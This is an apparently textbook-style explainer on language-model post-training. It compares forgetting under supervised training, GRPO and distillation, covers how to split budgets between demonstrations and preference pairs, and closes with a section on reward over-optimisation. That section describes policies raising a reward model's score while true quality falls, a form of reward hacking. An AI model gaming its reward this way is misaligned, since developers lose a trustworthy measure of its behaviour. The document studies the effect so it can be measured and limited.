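| **Model's own current answers** | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
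| **Answers from elsewhere** | Supervised training: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Learning from wrong answers had little effect on forgetting, but using the model's own answers had a large effect. This contradicts another 2025 paper, by Song Lai and colleagues, which attributes reduced forgetting to how reinforcement learning weights right and wrong answers. The result comes from one task and one model, but a second group reached the same conclusion using more tasks and models.

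### How recent the model's own answers have to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow precise instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a total. For supervised training, they used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then measured the loss in performance on the tasks they hadn't trained each model for, and on mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

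| Model and target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, precise instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
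| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training taught precise instructions better than reinforcement learning did, but it did more damage to the model's other abilities. That damage could extend well beyond benchmark questions to ordinary chat. On AlpacaEval, a chat test, the Llama model started with a win rate of 41.6% against GPT-4. Its win rate was 0.0% after supervised training on Countdown and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task.

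The KL penalty wasn't responsible for the difference. GRPO without it had about the same balance of gains and losses, except when the Llama models trained on precise instructions. Plain REINFORCE also forgot little, though it learned much less.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a model's own answers protect it from forgetting when those answers are all sampled before training. They used the starting model's correct answers for supervised training, and the models still forgot a great deal. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 under GRPO. When the researchers instead sampled new answers at the start of every pass, the models reached a similar accuracy on the target task with mild forgetting or none.

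This result does not fit easily with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Keeping only the correct answers from the starting model should give exactly the closest perfect solution, as in the digit example. One likely reason it fails is that the training set held at most five answers per prompt. Repeated training on those exact answers can move the model far from the distribution that produced them. In the small Llama, the KL divergence after this training was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Sampling again corrects the drift, because the new answers show where the model has moved.

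KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well here. Its correlation with the losses was only 0.52 across the smaller models, methods and tasks. Training on the 70-billion-parameter model's general-knowledge answers moved the small Llama further than training on its own answers did, but caused less forgetting. Developers can use KL divergence as a quick warning, but it can't replace tests of the abilities they want to keep.

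Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy training with a simulation of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training moves the model to cover every answer a teacher might give, while reinforcement learning moves it towards answers it can already produce. If the model is a single curve, it has to leave the old task to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised training. If the model already has a second curve for other tasks, reinforcement learning can shift that curve and leave the old one mostly unchanged. But reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far enough from anything the model could do.

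### How far the forgetting results apply to critique

In both studies, a mechanical check supplied the reward. A critic's scores may affect forgetting differently. With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO stops changing the model once every sampled answer is correct. A reward model nearly always scores some answers above others, so training can keep moving the model away from its starting point. The proof in *RL's Razor* covers only rewards of 0 and 1.

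InstructGPT's critique stage was on-policy and had a KL penalty. Even so, before OpenAI mixed in pretraining text, this stage hurt reading comprehension and translation more than instruction tuning did. Training a model on its own answers therefore doesn't prevent every loss of ability when the reward comes from a reward model.

A checklist that a model critic marks item by item has a maximum score, like a mechanical check, but the critic can be wrong about whether an answer has reached it. Dash and colleagues report gains in following instructions, which show that a model can learn a skill with such a score as its reward, but retention must be measured separately.

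Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues also started with finished assistants and trained them on one narrow task, whereas instruction tuning normally starts with a base model and uses a broad mixture, which includes examples of many of the abilities a developer wants to keep. The large losses in the table are therefore a better guide to adapting an existing assistant than to building one. Swamy and colleagues' results on summaries apply more directly to the critique stage, because their reward model learned from human preferences.

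### Memorising and generalising

Researchers often describe the difference more broadly, using the title of a 2025 paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). According to Karan and colleagues, the paper found that models tend to memorise the examples in supervised training, while what they learn through reinforcement learning can carry over to situations outside the training data. Swamy and colleagues say its evidence comes from reasoning tasks that involve images.

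The October 2026 preprint by Karan and colleagues disputes that supervised training is at fault. They kept the supervised loss function and changed the demonstrations. For each prompt, they wanted answers that preserve the expert's information but are as likely as possible to come from the model itself. The ideal distribution takes the starting model's probabilities, drops every unacceptable answer and scales up the rest, as in the digit example, where 0.3 and 0.1 became 0.75 and 0.25.

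Sampling until the model happens to give an acceptable answer would take too long on hard problems, so the method starts from the expert:

1. The model sees the question and the expert's solution, and begins a solution in its own words.
2. A program cuts this draft at a random point, and the model writes a new ending, still with the expert's solution in view.
3. The program compares how likely the old and new drafts are when the model can't see the expert's solution, and corrects for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each. It always accepts a draft that does better on this comparison, and sometimes accepts one that does worse.
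4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat ten times for each section of the solution, and the model then trains on the final version.

The table shows accuracy on the new task and the average score on older abilities. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given the expert's solution.

| Training | Chemistry, new / old | Hard mathematics, new / old | Medicine, new / old |
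|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% / 59.7% | 31.5% / 42.2% | 35.3% / 59.7% |
| Supervised, expert's words | 61.8% / 52.0% | 24.3% / 38.9% | 44.8% / 35.3% |
| Supervised, rewritten once | 61.3% / 55.8% | not tested | 45.7% / 51.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8% / 56.8% | 26.7% / 40.4% | 46.6% / 50.1% |
| GRPO | not tested | 45.7% / 41.4% | not tested |
| Supervised, rewritten repeatedly | 66.0% / 58.6% | 49.5% / 42.0% | 45.8% / 51.6% |

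In mathematics, training on expert solutions made the model worse at the kind of problem it had trained on. Training on rewritten solutions with the same loss function beat GRPO and also improved the model on two other sets of mathematics problems, AMC and GSM8K. Whether supervised training generalises therefore depends heavily on how the answers are worded. The wording also has to suit the model, since Qwen did badly when it trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo.

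The medical results are less clear. Self-distillation scored slightly higher on the new task, and a single rewrite preserved nearly as much as the full procedure. The MMLU score fell from 68.7% to 61.4% after training on the expert's original answers, and fell further, to 52.3%, with repeated rewriting. The average still favours rewriting, mainly because training on the original answers severely reduced the model's performance in school mathematics.

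The model trained with GRPO solved 45.7% of the hard mathematics problems but only 31.3% of those in MATH500, even though MATH500 comes from the same collection and includes easier problems. Differences in how the models formatted their answers may have affected the marking, so the size of the gains is less certain than their direction.

Rewriting happens only once, before training, but it takes a lot of computation. By the researchers' formula, rewriting a solution of the maximum length requires generating well over 100,000 tokens. But the method can use information that reinforcement learning would never find by sampling. Olmo 3 never solved some of the problems on the chemistry test, however many attempts it was given. After training on rewritten solutions, it solved one of them in 67.2% of attempts.

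### Separating the judgement from the answers

A model's own answers are useful for training only if something separates the good ones from the bad, such as a critic, a mechanical check or an expert's solution. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a variant of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. On average, the variant's updates are identical to those of ordinary supervised training. It pushes down all the model's answers in proportion to how often they occur, and since the probabilities must still add up to one, these pushes cancel out.

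Given such a test, the protection against forgetting seems to come mainly from training on answers close to what the model would currently write. SimPO with wrong answers from another model caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised training. DPO on pairs written by other models is off-policy in the same way, so developers shouldn't assume that it preserves old abilities just because it belongs to the critique stage. Supervised training on fresh answers, however, preserved most old abilities.

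Critique supplies a judgement of how good an answer is, which is most useful where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or a program can check one. The summarisation experiments suggest that a reward model can learn this judgement from fewer examples than a language model would need to learn the behaviour directly. This advantage depends on both the reward model and the new answers that the language model writes for it to score.

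Information about wrong answers may also help a model learn more, even if it doesn't reduce forgetting. On Countdown, GRPO raised the Llama model's accuracy by 60.4 points, while REINFORCE, which ignores wrong answers, raised it by 7.5. The two algorithms also differ in other ways. They performed similarly on Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry questions, so the size of this effect probably depends on the task.

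Demonstrations remain the most direct way to teach a model something it can't yet do, since neither a critic nor a mechanical check can reward an answer the model never produces. A developer with good demonstrations and no critic can have the model rewrite them in its own words, check that the content has survived, and keep most of the benefit for abilities the model already has. Someone still has to check the answers for errors and unfamiliar facts, because rewriting won't correct a confident error in the original or give the model a basis for facts it doesn't know.

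## Ordering the stages and dividing the data between them

Demonstrations usually come first because critique works only on answers that a model already gives. Developers still have to decide how many demonstrations to buy, when to stop training on them, and whether critique is worth paying for afterwards.

### Spending a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed annotation budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in more than 1,000 runs. Each run covered one task: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving the school maths problems in GSM8K. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 annotations, and demonstrations made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of them. The models trained on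 the demonstrations first and then, using DPO, on the pairs.

Below about 1,000 annotations, using only demonstrations worked best. With more annotations, mixtures of demonstrations and pairs did better, and the best ones often had three pairs for every demonstration. A good division could make up for having far fewer annotations. On every task except precise instructions, 5,000 annotations with a quarter in demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters in demonstrations. In maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

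Those results measure data by the number of annotations, but a demonstration may not cost the same as a preference pair. For the maths data, GPT-4o wrote demonstrations at $0.0023 each and labelled pairs at $0.0011 each. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and the $0.67 per preference label that Lee and colleagues paid. The table applies these prices to 10,000 annotations.

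| Demonstrations | Pairs | Cost with GPT-4o | Cost with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | $23.00 | $5,000–10,000 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | $14.00 | $6,275–7,525 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | $12.20 | $6,530–7,030 |
| 0 | 10,000 | $11.00 | $6,700 |

With GPT-4o, the $12.20 that pays for 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs would buy only about 5,300 demonstrations alone, so the price difference strengthens the case for pairs. That may not hold when people supply the data. The paper puts the human price ratio of demonstrations to pairs between 2:1 and 1:1, but its own figures give 1.5:1 at most, and at the bottom of the range a demonstration is cheaper than a pair. The two human prices also come from different kinds of work, so a developer should get quotes for the task at hand. In simulations with price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, pairs were still the better purchase in most cases once the model had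 some demonstrations. Demonstrations were better when the budget was small or when they cost much less than pairs.

The study leaves out the cost of training, which is reasonable when people label the data. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a rented GPU and cost $1.75, or $0.000175 per example. (The paper's figure is about 17 times lower, apparently because of a division error.) Training on an example therefore costs thousands of times less than having a person label it, but only about six times less than having GPT-4o label it, and the gap would be smaller for a larger model.

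### Why pairs alone failed at maths

When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. With enough preference pairs, the larger ones got better at writing summaries and following precise instructions, but made only modest progress in maths. The researchers call this the *cold-start problem*. Moving less than a tenth of the budget into demonstrations raised performance on maths by 15 to 20%.

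One of their test questions shows what the demonstrations contributed. A shopper is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

- The base model replied only that the boots cost $200.
- After 10,000 pairs, it wrote numbered steps, but most of them repeated the same meaningless sum.
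- After 1,000 demonstrations, it set out clear steps but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and answered $94.
- After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs, it answered $104.

The researchers read 50 such answers from each model and found the same pattern. Training on pairs alone encouraged some step-by-step working but didn't teach the required format or make the answers much more accurate.

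They suggest that DPO penalises the model for moving away from a reference model that often answers in a single phrase. A weaker penalty did help slightly. Another cause may be that the answers in the pairs came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so the base model was learning from contrasts between answers it would seldom have written itself. The runs with "no demonstrations" therefore depended on those 1,000 demonstrations, which were not counted in the budget.

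Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, but how much it matters depends on the base model. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to two base models without demonstrations. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 quickly reached about 71.5% on a set of maths benchmarks, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 2.1% to 3.0%. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI have also trained base models this way, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case. Demonstrations therefore don't always have to come first. A developer can check whether a base model needs them by sampling it a few dozen times per problem and counting how often it succeeds, which takes little compute.

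### When to switch to reinforcement learning

Ding and colleagues also asked how long to keep training on demonstrations before switching. They split the final score into two parts:

ceiling = score after instruction tuning + room for improvement by reinforcement learning

The ceiling is the score a model would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning, estimated by fitting an S-shaped curve to real runs. Longer instruction tuning usually raises the score the model has before reinforcement learning begins, but can shrink the gain that reinforcement learning adds.

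Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 889,000 maths solutions from DeepSeek-R1, stopped at different points, and ran reinforcement learning from each. Switching to reinforcement learning after 69.8 exaFLOPs of computation (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) gave an extrapolated ceiling of 80.7%. Switching after 698.4 exaFLOPs, ten times as much, raised the ceiling by 3.3 points to 84.0%, with 77.3 points from instruction tuning and 6.7 from reinforcement learning.

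Their rule is that reinforcement learning should start once the loss on held-out solutions is within 2% of its lowest value. On one dataset of easy problems, delaying the switch until the loss had risen by up to 10% helped a little. Beyond that, the room for improvement shrank sharply.

The size of the dataset mattered more than its efficiency early on. With only 1,000 solutions, the model reached 74.1% after 2.3 exaFLOPs, whereas it needed 174.6 to reach the same score with the full set. But the small set then stopped helping, and it left less room for reinforcement learning, 4.9 points on average compared with 7.3. For Llama 3.2, which knew less maths to begin with, the difference was dramatic:

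| Demonstrations for Llama 3.2 | After instruction tuning | Best score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| 102,000, easy problems | 52.4% | 53.9% |
| 102,000, hard problems | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| 889,000 | 67.7% | 70.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement in this study came from demonstrations. It covers only maths and one teacher's style of solution, so its results don't conflict with LIMA's success in ordinary chat, where the base model already had most of the skills it needed.

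### Scores that mislead

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that an instruction-tuned model's test score is an unreliable guide to which model to train further with reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and compared maths scores before and after reinforcement learning. In one set of runs with Llama 3, the earlier score explained only 43% of the variation in the later one.

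Choosing the shortest solutions raised the early score quickly, but the model ended up behind one trained on solutions of varied length. Eight passes over the same data also gave a better early score than two, but a worse model after reinforcement learning. In most experiments, though, two passes over half of the examples did better than one pass over all of them. OpenAI, too, made far fewer passes over the demonstrations for the InstructGPT models that went on to reinforcement learning.

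Kang and colleagues recommend two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out solutions, as in Ding and colleagues' rule. The other is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, for a large k. Suppose two models each get 30% of their answers right. The first solves the same 30% of problems every time, while the second solves 80% of the problems some of the time. Reinforcement learning can turn occasional successes into regular ones, so the second model has much more to gain, even though they would score the same on an ordinary test.

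Tests that resemble the training data can hide another loss of ability. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. Llama's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then fell, while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. The held-out loss kept falling, so it did not show the decline either.

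Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. In that range the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of the training problems, so its attempts included enough successes and failures to learn from. Even then, it rarely did better than the early peak. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 on general reasoning data:

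| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Maths and reasoning | Average of six other tests | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best early checkpoint for other tests | 59.7 | 55.3 | 61.4 |
| End of instruction tuning | 62.5 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 54.6 | 52.3 |

The average recovered most of its loss, but the ability to follow precise instructions did not recover at all.

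This seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, who found that long instruction tuning raised scores on science questions outside the training data. They think earlier studies found damage because they started from finished assistants rather than base models. That can't explain Jin and colleagues' results, since they also started from base models. The difference more likely comes from the choice of tests. Ding and colleagues used two sets of science and reasoning questions, which need the same careful working as maths, but there is no obvious reason why long maths training would teach a model to obey a word limit. The safest course is to save checkpoints throughout instruction tuning and test them both on abilities the data cover and on abilities they don't.

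Developers can also limit how much instruction tuning changes the model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a way to do this that is similar to PPO's. During reinforcement learning, models tuned this way improved slowly at first, but they kept producing more varied answers and eventually outperformed models given ordinary instruction tuning.

### When the critic could write the examples

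A model that can judge answers can usually write them too, so a developer paying for GPT-4 to label pairs of answers could have it write demonstrations instead. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two uses on single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, with several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi.

In the usual arrangement, the base model was first trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. The researchers kept this share small because more demonstrations of this kind had hardly improved Llama. For each of the remaining prompts, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model being trained, and the model was then trained on these choices with DPO. Finally, GPT-4 compared the finished model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 test instructions.

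Compared with training on GPT-3.5's answers to every prompt, adding GPT-4's critique could raise the win rate by more than 10 points, though the 7-billion-parameter Llama gained much less. But models trained on GPT-4's answers with no critique stage did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, critique added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's place. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent benefit of AI critique came from pairing a weak teacher with a strong critic.

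They illustrate the reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Critique of the student's answers, even with correct labels for 500,000 pairs, moves the student towards the best of what it already writes, which is still worse than what the teacher writes. Imitating the teacher therefore produces better answers. Critique could do better if the student sometimes wrote answers better than the teacher's, because critique, unlike imitation, could pick those out.

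The experiment has several limitations. GPT-4 was both critic and final judge, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, so it is surprising that they didn't win. But GPT-4 may also give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, which would favour the models that imitated it. Measuring this effect would require human judges. DPO used a fixed set of pairs, whereas Swamy and colleagues later got better results by having a reward model score newly generated answers. The models date from 2023, and the test measured only chat.

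*Balancing the Budget* offers a partial check on newer models. In its maths experiments, GPT-4o both wrote the demonstrations and scored the answers in the preference pairs, so teacher and critic were equally strong, and adding pairs gave only a modest improvement. In summarisation, where people supplied both kinds of data, a larger share of pairs was clearly worthwhile. Sharma and colleagues had expected human data to behave differently. People who write thousands of answers for pay may not write as well as they can judge, so the answers they prefer can be better than the ones they write.

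Labels and demonstrations may also differ in price. Sharma and colleagues note that a model critic has to read the prompt and both answers, which can cost more than writing one answer. On short maths problems, Raghavendra and colleagues paid half as much for a label as for a demonstration. Which is cheaper depends on how long the answers are and what the provider charges for text read and text written.

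A developer with access to a much stronger model, and permission to train on its answers, should therefore have it write the demonstrations first and then test whether its critique adds anything. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to imitate, but critique can still help them. For example, Lee and colleagues improved a dialogue model using judgements from a copy of the same model.

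### From three steps to many

Open developers have kept the basic order of InstructGPT's stages but changed the amount of data in each and added a stage with verifiable rewards. The figures for Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1 come from the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook. The figures for Olmo 3 come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies the model's 7-billion-parameter checkpoints.

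| Model | Demonstrations | Preference data | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 13,000 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 31,000 prompts, scored by a reward model |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts, checked mechanically |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Over 100,000, then about 800,000 | Used for reward models in the last step | Reasoning problems and general requests |
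| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | About 2.3 million | About 200,000 pairs | About 105,000 prompts, with verifiable rewards |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | About 2.2 million, on top of the Think data | About 260,000 pairs | The same stage as Think |

Each of Tülu 3's training stages had a different purpose. Demonstrations taught the model to follow instructions in general and gave it a foundation in maths and programming. Preference pairs greatly improved its results in chat comparisons and also helped with skills. A short run of reinforcement learning then improved core skills such as maths while leaving other abilities about the same. The developers of OLMo 2 used the same recipe, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the stage with verifiable rewards notably improved the models at both sizes it compares.

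Olmo 3 Instruct has about eight demonstrations for every preference pair, whereas three pairs per demonstration worked well for Raghavendra and colleagues. They tuned each model for a single task with at most 20,000 annotations. Olmo 3's developers were teaching one model many skills, and they could reuse large public collections of model-written answers as demonstrations. A developer who buys new data to adapt a model to one narrow task is in a situation closer to that of Raghavendra and colleagues.

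The division also varies with the skill. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that rebuilt most of Olmo 3's later training to test the effects of pretraining data, reproduces the breakdown, part of which is as follows:

| Type of data in Olmo 3 Instruct | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 302,406 | 30,248 |
| Tool use | 227,579 | None |
| Programming in Python | 186,345 | 24,096 |
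| Precise instructions | 136,833 | 41,724 |
| Science | 99,268 | 26,134 |
| Synthetic conversations with several turns | None | 10,000 |

Tool use gets only demonstrations, perhaps because a model must learn the exact format for calling a tool before anyone can usefully compare its attempts. Precise instructions get about one pair for every three demonstrations, a much higher share of pairs than ordinary conversation gets.

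### Repeated rounds

A developer can go through a stage more than once. Meta put Llama 2 through five rounds of RLHF, and Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as trained in many rounds.

DeepSeek R1 alternated between the two kinds of training:

1. DeepSeek took reasoning samples from R1-Zero, filtered them heavily, and used them as demonstrations for a fresh copy of the base model.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving.
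3. It sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones, and trained on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning and the rest general requests.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, with mechanical checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

An earlier round of reinforcement learning produced the demonstrations that come first in this list. Developers without a suitable teacher can therefore get around the cold-start problem by running a rough version of reinforcement learning on a capable base model, cleaning up its best answers, and restarting training with those as demonstrations.

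### Doing both at once

Several research groups have tried to merge the stages into a single step that both imitates expert solutions and rewards the model's own answers. LUFFY mixes expert solutions with the model's attempts. UPT chooses between imitation and reinforcement learning for each prompt, depending on how well the model is doing. Prefix-RFT gives the model the opening of an expert solution and has it write the rest. *RLSR* (2025) describes a related method that uses demonstrations to calculate a reward for the model's own answers and can replace instruction tuning or follow it.

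Ding and colleagues compared merged methods with separate stages on Qwen 2.5. Within 25 exaFLOPs, two merged methods, LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, reached about 71.5%, as did plain reinforcement learning, while instruction tuning reached only 69.8%. The two merged methods then levelled off, with LUFFY's ceiling estimated at 72.7%. Instruction tuning alone kept improving to 76.9%, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised the score to 78.1%. Another merged method, SRFT, was unstable, with scores that fluctuated 2.6 times as much as those of ordinary reinforcement learning. UPT did very well on a version of Qwen already specialised in maths but worse than GRPO on the general version.

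The separate stages had far more demonstrations, up to 889,000 against 37,000 problems for the merged methods. Ding and colleagues consider the comparison fair because they found that the merged methods did worse when given the full set. But the comparison shows only that separate stages do better when a developer has enough computation and expert solutions for a long first stage. When either is scarce, a merged method may be the better choice, at least for a base model that is already good at the task.

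### Training specialists and combining them

Many of the newest open-weight models use a different arrangement, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. According to Lambert, Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash was the first to document it in its modern form. The order is:

1. One round of instruction tuning gives all later versions a common starting point.
2. Developers make several copies and train each in one field, such as mathematics or programming, with more demonstrations and a great deal of reinforcement learning.
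3. A final model learns from all of these specialists.

In the last step, the final model writes its own answers, and the specialist for that field computes the probability it would have given each token. Suppose the final model gave a token it wrote a probability of 0.5, and the specialist gave it only 0.05. The logarithm of the final model's probability divided by the specialist's is 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the final model gave the next token 0.3 and the specialist gave it 0.9, the logarithm is −1.1, and training makes that token more likely. Averaged over many answers, these logarithms give the usual KL penalty, with a specialist in place of the reference model.

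This combines the detailed guidance of demonstrations with on-policy training. Using separate specialists also reduces the risk that one field's training will interfere with another's, as happened when extra maths data weakened instruction following in the trials for Olmo 3. The drawback is that developers must train and store many large models. Kimi K3's developers used nine specialists, and the developers of DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

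Even among models trained with distillation, the order of stages varies. Nemotron 3 Ultra went through two consecutive rounds of distillation, while GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation. Cohere instead built Command A by merging the weights of specialist models, which avoids the extra training that distillation requires. Lambert notes that laboratories are far from unanimous about distillation, and its popularity doesn't show that it would beat one long run of mixed reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation.

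## How training on critique goes wrong

The critique stage makes high-scoring answers more likely, and some answers score well by mistake. A reward model may have learned its critics' preferences imperfectly, the critics may like the wrong things or miss errors, and a rubric may ask for something its writer didn't want. Stronger optimisation makes answers that score well for any of these reasons more common.

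### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a language model against them. The gold model could score any answer, so the researchers knew the "true" reward throughout.

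They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward R followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β ln d)

where α governs the early improvement and β how quickly it is lost. They chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

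Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, and the measured score equals d. These coefficients are invented, and real scores don't rise in a perfectly straight line.

| d | KL divergence | Measured score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The slope of the true reward is 1 − 0.2d, so quality peaks at d = 5. By d = 10, the measured score is twice what it was at that peak, but the answers are no better than at the start. Nobody would reach these distances with best-of-n sampling alone. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, and 60,000 samples give a d of about 3.2. Reinforcement learning moves much further for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

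Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes, the first of which is noise. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then, on average, only half of any gain in the score is real. But the true reward still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

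Training on more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons worked no better than one, whereas using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods. They found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how these win rates changed with d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model.

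Over-optimisation shows up when the training score keeps rising while an independent measure, such as fresh human comparisons or a critic trained on separate labels, levels off or falls. Better demonstrations would probably not prevent it. When Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter language model instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the answers started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Better demonstrations might similarly let a developer stop earlier, without making the reward model any harder to exploit.

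### Stopping earlier, asking again and using several reward models

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. In runs by Gao and colleagues, it had only the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the measured score but left the true reward unchanged. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, developers who use the penalty still have to find the point where quality peaks.

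Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the right limit depends on the amount of critique. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence. The argument treats answer quality as a bell curve. The best of N random answers is then about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. Moving by K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. A developer should therefore raise K in line with ln M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so the KL limit can roughly double, but the greatest possible gain rises by only about 41%.

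To test this, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. With the smallest of these, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward and plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Growth remained slow when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. But the researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, and none of the labels came from people.

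Developers can also collect fresh critique on the model's current answers and train a new reward model partway through. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives a total of

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so the extra rounds add βd ln k. With β = 0.1 and d = 5, two rounds add 0.35 and four add 0.69. Every doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so later rounds are worth less and less. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Even then, fresh critique recovers only the losses that β describes, leaving those due to noise.

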